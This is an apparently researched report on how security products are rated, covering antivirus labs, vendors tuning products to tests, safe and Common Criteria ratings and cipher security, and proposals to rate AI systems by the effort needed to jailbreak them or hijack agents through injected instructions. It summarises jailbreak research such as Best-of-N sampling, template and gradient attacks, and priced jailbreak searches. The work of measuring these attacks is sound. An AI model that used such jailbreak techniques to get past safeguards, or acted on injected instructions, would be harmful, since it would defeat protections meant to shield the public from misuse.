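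The shortcut could also weaken protection, because malware hidden in an exempt file might escape scanning. The laboratories said they would revoke all affected awards from 2015 and impose stricter controls on participants.

Tencent threatened to sue AV-TEST. In *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (2015), He Yini quoted a Tencent manager, Wu Bo, who argued that a minimal loss of security was worth a remarkable gain in speed. Wu also said that Tencent, unlike Qihoo, had submitted exactly the product its users had. The laboratories found the exemptions in all recent public versions, which supported him on that point. Tencent had tuned its public product to the test, while Qihoo's rating was for a configuration that few customers used.

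### Why a perfect score stopped ranking products

If a test uses a known list of malware, a vendor can do well on it without hiding anything. For many years the most important such list was the WildList, which researcher Joe Wells started in the early 1990s to record which viruses were infecting people's computers. Volunteers, many of them from antivirus companies, sent in samples, and a virus joined the main list once two volunteers had reported it. To earn the VB100 award, a product had to detect everything on that list and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures*.

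By 1999 most products could detect nearly everything on the WildList, which held two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 viruses known to researchers. Vesselin Bontchev, who worked for an antivirus company and reported to the list himself, argued in *The WildList* that testers should use it only to rule out bad products, and should test those that passed further. He described a customer that had 3,500 workstations infected by a virus then rare in the United States. Someone had downloaded it to test antivirus products and released it by accident.

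The list also became less representative. In *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!* (2007), Marx and Dessmann reported that AV-TEST was receiving about 225,000 new malware files a month, while the WildList was gaining about 20 entries. Many of those files were variants of the same malware, so the numbers exaggerate the gap. But the list covered only malware that spreads by itself, and by then 83% of new malware was Trojan horses, which do not. Each edition was also at least 40 days old when it appeared.

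Vendors also had some influence over which viruses were on the test list. Bontchev described a virus that had infected hundreds of sites, many of them customers of two large vendors, but neither vendor had reported it to the list. He suspected that some companies avoided reporting viruses that their current products missed. Marx and Dessmann raised the same possibility but called it speculation.

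Virus Bulletin claimed only that a pass showed basic competence. Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, wrote that "nothing on the list should be new to vendors" and that products should pass regularly. The award was meant to identify reliable companies at a time when fake security software was spreading, and a long record of passes mattered more than any single result. But in *The “undead” WildList*, AV-Comparatives recalled that most vendors' technical staff at a 2007 workshop had admitted that the industry loved the list because it was easy to pass and good for marketing. A product advertised with 100% detection sells better than one advertised with 98%, even if the 98% comes from a much harder test.

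ESET, a security company, passed VB100 tests for 18 years before it left the program in 2020 to focus on other tests. By then, another pass would have given a buyer very little information about how ESET compared with its rivals.

VB100 now uses malware that changes from test to test. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a product must detect at least 75% of it. Virus Bulletin also awards grades, with A+ for 99.5% or more, but advises against using them to compare products, because a product that misses a file in the static test may still stop that file when it runs. The result is useful as a minimum requirement. For example, some vendors pay for a private VB100 test to support an application to Microsoft's program for antivirus makers.

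### MITRE's results without a ranking

MITRE, an American nonprofit, tried to give buyers more detail. Since 2019, its ATT&CK Evaluations have tested the security products that organizations use by imitating the methods of real hacking groups. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step of the simulated attack, but doesn't rank the products.

Vendors made their own headline scores from this detail. After the 2024 round, Stefania Viscusi's article *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* credited the security company with detecting all 80 simulated attacks without delay. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, claimed that its product had identified 100% of the techniques the attackers used in the last two rounds. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only the flattering results, using settings unrealistic for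 customers, or both. A product can also detect every attack by raising so many alerts that its users stop reading them.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from MITRE's evaluations in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). The number of participants had already fallen from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024, according to Techzine, and only 11 took part in 2025. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritize its product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason. This is plausible because the evaluations take a lot of staff time. But a company that already advertises a perfect score also has little to gain from another round and could lose its best marketing claim.

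MITRE broadened the 2025 round to include attacks on cloud services and to test, for the first time, whether products noticed attackers gathering information about a target. It also put more emphasis on stopping attacks and on the quality of alerts, according to SC Media. That should make an empty claim of 100% harder to sustain, but a harder test may also cost vendors more to enter. Even detailed results can't help a buyer compare a participant with Microsoft if Microsoft doesn't take part.

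### What the countermeasures can stop

A laboratory can keep vendors from submitting special versions by getting its copy as a customer would and leaving the settings alone. AV-TEST tested 16 home products in May and June for its *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026), using default settings and the latest public versions. This would defeat a vendor that simply sent in a stronger build. To catch Qihoo, a tester would also have had to check that the download was the one ordinary customers in China received, and neither precaution would have exposed Tencent.

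Default settings do not suit every product, especially those that companies configure before use. Virus Bulletin allows other settings but reports any significant change and the reason for it. It may refuse changes that would make the result irrelevant to most users.

New samples prevent a vendor from preparing for a known list. They work less well if the product sends data to the vendor during the test, as Tencent's did, because the vendor may then learn what the laboratory is using before the next round. AV-TEST used a simple check in which it changed only the file names and measured the speed again. Changing the samples means that results from different dates are no longer comparable, so a laboratory that wants to rank products has to test them all at the same time.

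Penalties for false alarms discourage vendors from making a product flag anything unusual. How well they work depends on which programs the laboratory counts as harmless. Qihoo had switched on detection of key generators and cracked software for the 2015 tests. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) does not count flagging such programs as a false alarm, so a vendor could switch on this detection for a test without risking a false-alarm penalty.

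Virus Bulletin's publication rules limit selective reporting. A vendor that pays for a public VB100 test cannot make it private after a bad result, and vendors cannot publish a private test that went well. Anthropic was under no such published rule when it commissioned the Trajectory Labs test. Antivirus vendors can still rehearse, because Virus Bulletin offers private tests to companies deciding whether to join the public program.

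The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and laboratories, has a standard for how both should behave. Virus Bulletin (2025) designed its 2026 tests to comply with version 1.3. Under the standard, the laboratory publishes a test plan and gives advance notice, vendors can comment before and after the test, and AMTSO audits how the laboratory ran it. This makes hidden rules and unfair treatment easier to detect. But advance notice also gives vendors time to prepare, and a laboratory could follow the standard while running a test that every product passes.

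### Testing agents on the developer's servers

Many of these precautions would work for AI agents. A tester could open an ordinary customer account, keep the default settings, write new scenarios and measure utility alongside attack success. The tester could also rename the tools and companies in a scenario, which would roughly correspond to AV-TEST's check on Tencent. New names should make no difference, so if the attack success rate rose sharply, the developer probably tuned the agent to the original version.

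The largest difference between antivirus products and AI agents is that most leading agents run on the developer's servers. An antivirus laboratory can keep the installer it tested and later compare it with a customer's copy. The developer of a hosted agent can change the model, its instructions or its filters without notice, and an outside tester has no copy to compare. Antivirus products that rely on online lookups already have a milder form of this problem.

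A tester could repeat part of the test months later from accounts with no visible connection to the laboratory. This would reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one. The tester would need about 2,300 independent attempts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 2%. Even if the results clearly differed, the tester would not know whether the developer had cheated or just updated the product.

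Testers also often depend on the developer for access, much as the antivirus laboratories depended on Qihoo for its software. The organizers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had to ask vendors to turn off external safeguards, which outsiders can't do themselves. A developer that dislikes a test can refuse to help, or decline to take part as Microsoft did with MITRE.

Finally, the developer of a hosted agent can see more of the test than Tencent could. Every attack passes through the developer's servers, where staff could read it and fix the weakness before the tester publishes the result. Unless the developer agrees not to keep or use records of the attacks, a held-out test is reliably secret only until its first run.

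## Safes, certified products and ciphers: ratings by the attacker's effort

Antivirus scores and attack success rates count how many of a tester's attacks get through. Safes, certified security products and ciphers are rated instead by how much work an attacker would have to do. A safe's label states this work in minutes, a certified smartcard earns points for the time, skill and equipment an attacker would need, and cryptographers count steps of computation. In 2002 the researcher Stuart Schechter proposed expressing the attacker's work in money.

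### Minutes to open a safe

UL, an American testing company formerly named Underwriters Laboratories, rates burglary-resistant safes under its UL 687 standard. Two common classes are TL-15 and TL-30. TL stands for "tool", and the number is how many minutes of net working time the safe must withstand. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so it stops when the testers change a drill bit or discuss what to try next. A real burglary would therefore take far longer than the rated time, as the retailer Safe and Vault Store points out.

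UL's testers also have advantages few burglars have. Two of them work together, they study the manufacturer's blueprints, and they can take the safe apart beforehand. They succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it. On a TL-15 safe they may use common hand tools, including electric ones, and TL-30 adds abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. Neither class covers cutting torches, which UL allows in the TRTL-30 class.

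Buyers can easily misread the minutes in a safe's rating. Plain TL-15 and TL-30 ratings cover attacks on the door and front face, according to the standard's scope in KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe*. *UL Rated Safes*, a guide by the manufacturer American Security Safes, gives a limit of only five minutes for the body of a TL-15 safe. A safe with a strong door can therefore earn the label even though a burglar who can reach the back may get in much sooner. Buyers can look for the suffix x6, which means that the testers attacked all six sides.

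The minutes also don't measure resistance to a thief who works out the combination. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) treats covert opening separately from forced entry, and combination locks have their own UL ratings. Even so, an owner can compare the minutes with the time guards need to respond to an alarm, and some insurers require a TL-rated safe for certain levels of coverage.

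An early essay in the online archive Packet Storm presented these ratings as a model for computer security. But someone attacking software can practice on a private copy for months and then break into the victim's copy in seconds. A useful rating for software has to count that preparation, which UL's timed test does not include.

### Points for a certified product

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smartcards and operating systems, does count preparation. The product's maker usually pays a licensed laboratory, whose evaluators look for possible attacks and score each one on five factors. Version 3.1 of the evaluation method sets these points:

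| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient attacker, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
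| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialized, 7 for custom-built, 9 for several custom-built kinds |

The evaluators add up the points, and the easiest attack they find determines the product's level of resistance:

| Points for the easiest attack | The product resists attackers whose potential is |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | No level |
| 10–13 | Basic |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic |
| 20–24 | Moderate |
| 25 or more | High |

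Suppose an expert (6 points) with easy access to a product (1) could break into it in three weeks (4), using restricted design documents (3) and only standard equipment (0). The total is 14, so the product resists attackers with enhanced-basic potential. If the maker claimed only that level, the product can still earn its certificate despite this known flaw.

If the evaluator decided that a proficient attacker could do the same work, the total would fall to 11 and the product would miss its claimed level, so the maker has a reason to argue for "expert". National certification bodies review the laboratories' work, which limits this pressure, but the line between "proficient" and "expert" is still a matter of judgment.

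A maker can also gain points by keeping its design secret. An attack that depends on critical knowledge scores 11 points for that knowledge alone, which is enough for a basic rating. If the knowledge became public, a product's total of 25 would drop to 14, two levels lower, even though the product had not changed. Evaluators may also disagree about what is already public, a problem Ruiz Gualda (2009) raised in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*.

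Makers have more room to game the choice of claims than the scoring. As the testing laboratory atsec (2024) explains, evaluators judge each product against the requirements in its own Security Target, a document that the maker usually writes. Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified on the assumption that any system it communicated with was under the same management and security policy. That could be true of a closed office network but not of a computer connected to the internet. A buyer who saw only the certificate would not have known about the assumption.

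Smartcard evaluators use a modified method. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, then adds the two scores. The distinction matters because a published script can make a difficult attack easy to repeat. Suppose experts in several fields need more than four months to find an attack that an amateur can then repeat in less than a day. On the scale given by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, finding the attack scores 13 points for time and expertise, and repeating it scores 3. The total of 16 does not show that most of the difficulty would disappear once someone published the method.

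### What 128 bits of security means

Cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to carry out the best known attack. If that attack takes about 2ⁿ basic operations, such as trying one key, the cipher has n bits of security. For 128 bits, an attacker who could try a billion billion keys per second would need

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 operations

(3.4 × 10^38) / 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 11 trillion years

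On average, the attacker would find the key in half that time. Each bit doubles the work, so a new attack that removes ten bits divides the work needed to break the cipher by about 1,000.

A system's key can have more bits than its security rating. Elliptic-curve systems, which protect much of the internet's traffic, commonly use 256-bit keys but are rated at about 128 bits. The best published attack on them takes about 2^128 steps, which is the square root of the number of possible keys, 2^256.

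Nobody has proved that better attacks on these systems don't exist. Cryptographers gain confidence from years of failed attempts, including attacks on deliberately weakened versions. AES-128, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in ten rounds. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had sped up an attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. This did not change the full cipher's rating. Even the faster attack needs 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, as the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*.

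### How HAWK lost its rating

On the same day, Anthropic published a far more damaging attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

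| Version of HAWK | Estimated attack cost before | Estimated attack cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a weakened version for testing attacks | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Straznickas and Weis (2026) give the figures for the two larger versions in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. They also recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. Anthropic wrote that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, meaning that users would need keys twice as large for the same security. Measured in bits, the strength fell by only 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. But because each bit doubles the work, losing 42 bits made HAWK-512 about four trillion times easier to break.

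The estimates for the larger versions are in gates, the elementary steps of a computer circuit. Trying a single AES key takes many thousands of gates. NIST estimates that searching all AES-128 keys takes about 2^143 gates and uses that figure as the minimum for its lowest security category. The estimate for breaking HAWK-512 had been seven bits above this minimum and was now 35 bits below it, at 2^108 gates, which is still too much work for anyone to do in practice. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the designer Léo Ducas said that HAWK could still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete.

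A rating in bits covers the work of running an attack but not the work of discovering it. For HAWK, the $100,000 is a rough price for the discovery, but it leaves out the earlier research that Claude built on. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that an attacker who knew a certain hidden symmetry could halve the number of security bits, and Claude found a usable symmetry. Ducas said three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached similar results later the same week. HAWK may therefore have been unusually cheap to break by then, and the next scheme could cost much more to break.

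If AI gives an amateur some of an expert's skill, Common Criteria scores will also need revising. An attack that required an expert in 2020 might require only a proficient attacker with a good model in 2026, which would lower its score by three points for expertise and possibly more for time.

New attacks can also turn out to be wrong. A month before Anthropic's announcement, another team had conjectured a much faster attack on HAWK. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing the conjecture over two days with the help of AI models. The conjecture implied that doubling HAWK's size would multiply the number of steps in the attack by about eight. In the experiments, a quantity closely related to that number grew about 360-fold. A member of the team later accepted that the conjecture relied on an invalid assumption. If NIST had re-rated HAWK based on the conjecture alone, it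 would have rejected the scheme for the wrong reason.

### The price of a new flaw

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) measures a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Schechter wanted a measure that buyers could understand and that included the effort of finding flaws. Buyers could compare the cost to break with the value of what they want to protect, because a thief seeking money would not spend $1,000 to steal $100.

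He proposed finding this cost by paying for flaws. Suppose a company offers a reward for a flaw in a rival's product and buys one for $5,000. A criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price, so the rival's product costs at most $5,000 to break. The company then offers $20,000 for any flaw in its own product and fixes each one until the reports stop. By Schechter's reasoning, its product now costs at least $20,000 to break and is more secure than the rival's. To avoid overpaying, the company could start with a small reward and raise it gradually. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase without telling the rival what the flaw was.

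The upper limit is more reliable because it is based on a flaw that someone sold. For example, *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) reports a security researcher's claim that Russian hackers had sold an exploit for a serious Windows flaw for $4,000. An attacker therefore needed at most $4,000 to obtain it. But the hackers sold it to anyone who could pay, so finding the flaw may have cost them far more than the price of one copy.

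The lower limit assumes that anyone who can find a flaw for less than the reward will look for it and report it. But a researcher may not want to spend months on a search that could earn nothing, or may sell the flaw to a government that pays more. The anonymous guide *What Is a Bug Worth?* describes bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, as the fastest way to get paid but the least lucrative. Fixing each reported flaw also doesn't necessarily make the next one harder to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate over long periods.

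Unclaimed prizes can also give false confidence. In 2023 and 2024 a research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered cash for breaking test versions of McEliece, an encryption system from 1978 that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. Each version was labeled with the work a brute-force attack would take, in bits. By the deadline in May 2024, nobody had broken one above 83 bits, though each harder one carried a $10,000 prize. In August 2026 Saarinen reported breaking five of them with a method that came out of AI experiments. The one labeled 252 bits took just over six minutes on a laptop. The method works only on particular settings and does not break the standard version of McEliece.

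High prices don't necessarily mean strong security either. A flaw in a popular phone is worth more than an equally well-hidden flaw in an obscure one, because buyers can use it against more people. Schechter acknowledged that his comparison of $1,000 with $100 fails if the thief can reuse the attack ten times or more. Allodi infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market because researchers still had few measurements of how attackers make such decisions (*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, 2018). Ozment (2004) treated Schechter's scheme as an auction and suggested improvements, but also identified some fundamental problems.

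A company can also game a bounty by narrowing what it pays for. When Johann Rehberger got an attack past Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic told him the mode was working as designed. If a bounty excluded behavior that was working as designed, an attack like his would earn nothing, and the product would appear as expensive to break as before.

### Why these ratings hold up

Ratings of attacker effort work best when the target stays the same. A safe's door does not change after the sale, and everyone who attacked HAWK-512 attacked the same algorithm. Smartcards often can't be updated, so a certificate for one version suits them. GlobalPlatform notes that connected devices often receive regular patches, so the product in use may soon differ from the one the laboratory evaluated. Ratings of AI agents by attacker effort face the same problem.

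It also helps to assume that the attacker already knows the design. UL gives its testers the blueprints, and cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key, so a leaked design document lowers neither rating. The Common Criteria adds points when an attack requires secret knowledge, so a leak can lower its rating. Those points may, however, describe the work facing a real attacker more accurately.

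Ciphers have the further advantage that anyone can attack them and publish the result. NIST posts all relevant comments on candidate signature schemes in full. In one from February 2026, Le, Bros and colleagues reported an attack that lowered the security of one version of a scheme called SNOVA from 310 bits to about 181 (*Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, 2026). A company selling a product with a weakened cipher could not keep quoting the old figure for long without someone noticing.

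Other ratings change more slowly. A Common Criteria certificate becomes less informative as attacks improve, but the product gets a new evaluation only if its maker requests and pays for one. An old safe keeps its 30-minute rating even if burglars can now buy better saws.

Even in cryptography, outsiders can correct a rating only if they know about the attack. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. NIST (2026) had already urged organizations to adopt those standards faster.

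Three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency had published a list of algorithms that organizations should look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". If he is right, the usual rating of 128 bits for these curves is too high, but the public has no figure to replace it.

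## Proposals to report AI robustness by attacker budget

Several research groups now rate AI systems by how much work it takes to get past their protections, roughly as UL rates safes. They measure that work in hours, attempts, computation or dollars. Most of these groups study jailbreaks, so their figures apply less directly to agents that outsiders try to hijack.

### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its specialists took to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a range of malicious requests. On the first system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the second, developing a new jailbreak took more than seven hours of expert work. Both attacks concerned biological misuse and worked about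 equally well. The UK government called the difference a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

That ratio comes from one evaluation of each system. If the first expert had taken half an hour to come across the public weakness, the improvement would have been about 14-fold.

The time needed to jailbreak a system also depends on the system and the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, described a model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

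The institute's testers can also know far more than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately. The team included specialists in attacking AI and in biosecurity. An hour of their work could achieve as much as days of an outsider's, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

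In 2026 the institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a different system from the one OpenAI went on to offer. It also can't be added to the earlier trend from ten minutes to seven hours, because those tests concerned biology.

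### Attempts and computation

Attempts are easier to count than hours. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues sent models many random variations of the same harmful request. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose fairly predictably with the number of attempts, so a developer could set the rate it reported by deciding how many attempts to allow.

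*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) shows that the limit on attempts also affects comparisons between models. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 barely helped attackers against Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, but against OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, most of the attackers' improvement came between 10 and 50 attempts. A test that stopped at 10 would have overstated the gpt-oss models' advantage in robustness.

Attempts also differ in cost. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduces published attacks, found that two of the most successful used far more text per query than three others with competitive success rates. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put different attacks on one scale by estimating the arithmetic each requires. Processing L tokens (pieces of text) with a model of N parameters takes about

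2 × N × L operations

One proposal is to add up the computation used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge, then report the average spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

The researchers tried three attacks on small open models, with up to ten queries for each of 200 harmful requests. One attack uses ready-made templates, another has a language model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third uses gradients, which requires access to the model's weights. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Computation is in trillions of operations.

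| Attack | Computation, ordinary model | Computation, safety-trained model | Success within ten queries, ordinary | Success within ten queries, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| Rewriting | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient | Never reached half | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

The extra training raised the cost of the rewriting attack by 43% but the cost of the template attack by only 16%. An attacker would choose the templates, which were cheapest against both versions. The training also made the gradient attack more successful, so a developer that published only one row could show a large gain, a small one or a loss.

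Measuring robustness by the computation an attack needs has its own drawback, because a developer could improve its score by making its model less efficient. To succeed on half of the requests, the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computation. Much of the apparent gain in robustness could therefore come from the larger model needing more computation to run.

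Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not impossible. None of these models came close to that goal, since the gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for all 200 requests, or one to three minutes each.

A budget measured in attempts or computation leaves out the attacker's ability, which mattered against every model that Kurakin and colleagues tested. Becoming more capable doesn't automatically help defending models keep up with better attackers. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness.

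### A price in dollars

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, began publishing a price for jailbreaking each leading model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests first and dropped those that did badly.

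| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested cost $58. According to the technical report, however, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

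The price also depends on what the attacker wants. The same tests give three prices for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 on cyber threats alone. Dividing the total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would expect to pay $206 if they try each combination briefly before testing it fully, or $954 if they skip the brief trial. The highest price is about 40 times the lowest, as wide a gap as between the institute's two systems. Timm and colleagues note that the choice of calculation does not change the models' ranking.

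These prices cover the fees for using the models, but not the attacker's time or the cost of building FAR.AI's tools. They also assume random search. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker with the same tools would pay much less in fees.

Mistakes by the automated judge may have raised the prices. When people checked a sample of answers, mainly from earlier models, they found that the judge had missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every jailbreak, even one that worked on all the biology requests would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge counted ten biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, so its misses cannot have been spread that evenly. Still, they may partly explain why it counted none on Grok 4.5.

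The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000, so an attacker might need to try more than 300 combinations. But the limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same collection. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems.

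The security company Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Paying an expert for a few hours would probably cost less than $14,000. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before release, so these results do not directly contradict FAR.AI's later test of the public model. However, the institute expected further testing to find similar attacks.

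Claude Fable 5 had also been patched by the time FAR.AI tested it in mid-July. The US government had restricted access to the model in June because of a single cyber jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Access resumed on 1 July, after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

One vendor's benchmark, Adversarial Cost to Exploit, measures how much an automated attacker spends on tokens before it breaches an agent. On HN Showcase, the vendor reports an average of $10.21 for an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, about ten times as much as for any of the other five inexpensive models tested. Even $10.21 would be a trivial expense for a thief if the agent could send money.

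### From effort to expected harm

A developer still has to decide how much effort an attack should require. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects that effort to risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm over weeks or months.

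The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time. The developer combines the curves into E(r), the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. If an attacker would otherwise make Q requests per day, then

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

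where p_open(t) is the chance of causing the harm after t days with an unprotected assistant, and p_safe(t) is the chance with a protected one. In other words, safeguards don't stop the attacker but make the same progress take longer. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates this sum for a world with the protected assistant, subtracts the sum for a world without any assistant, and compares the difference with its risk limit.

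Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and safeguards double the time that any amount of progress takes. An attacker willing to spend eight months then gets only as far as they would have in four months with an unprotected assistant. These numbers and the others below are invented.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, protected assistant |
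|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 months | 20% | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 1.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% |

With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant adds 0.69 expected successes and the protected one adds 0.15. The safeguards therefore remove almost four fifths of the added risk, even though a persistent attacker can still get past them.

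This answer depends only partly on the red team's results. With the same safeguards, the protected assistant would add 0.27 successes a year instead of 0.15 if 40% of attackers would persist for eight months and only 30% gave up after two. Experts have to estimate attackers' persistence, the number of attempts and the damage, with few real cases to learn from. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates but warn that excessive caution would burden companies needlessly.

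The model also treats attempts as independent. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) drops to almost zero for everyone, and the added risk in the example returns to 0.69. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a leak. With their illustrative numbers, each attempt takes so long that risk took three months to pass the limit, and a developer that reacted within one month would have been in time. But the simulation assumes that the leak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes widely known.

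Another weak assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant. A real attacker might find the requests the safeguards handle badly and get the rest of the information elsewhere.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. That is often the case with agents. An injected instruction can make an agent send a payment in seconds, so the developer does not have a month to respond.

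### Ways to inflate the budget

A developer that wants to report a large attacker budget could hire weak testers or tell them little about the defense. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer choose testers for their record of evading safeguards, pay them well for success, and exclude anyone with a stake in the company. They would also give the testers at least as much information as real attackers have. An independent laboratory could go further and publish the result even if the developer objects.

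A large amount of testing can also be mistaken for evidence of robustness. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. To judge the model's robustness from that search, a buyer would need to know how many jailbreaks it found and how much computation it had used before finding each one.

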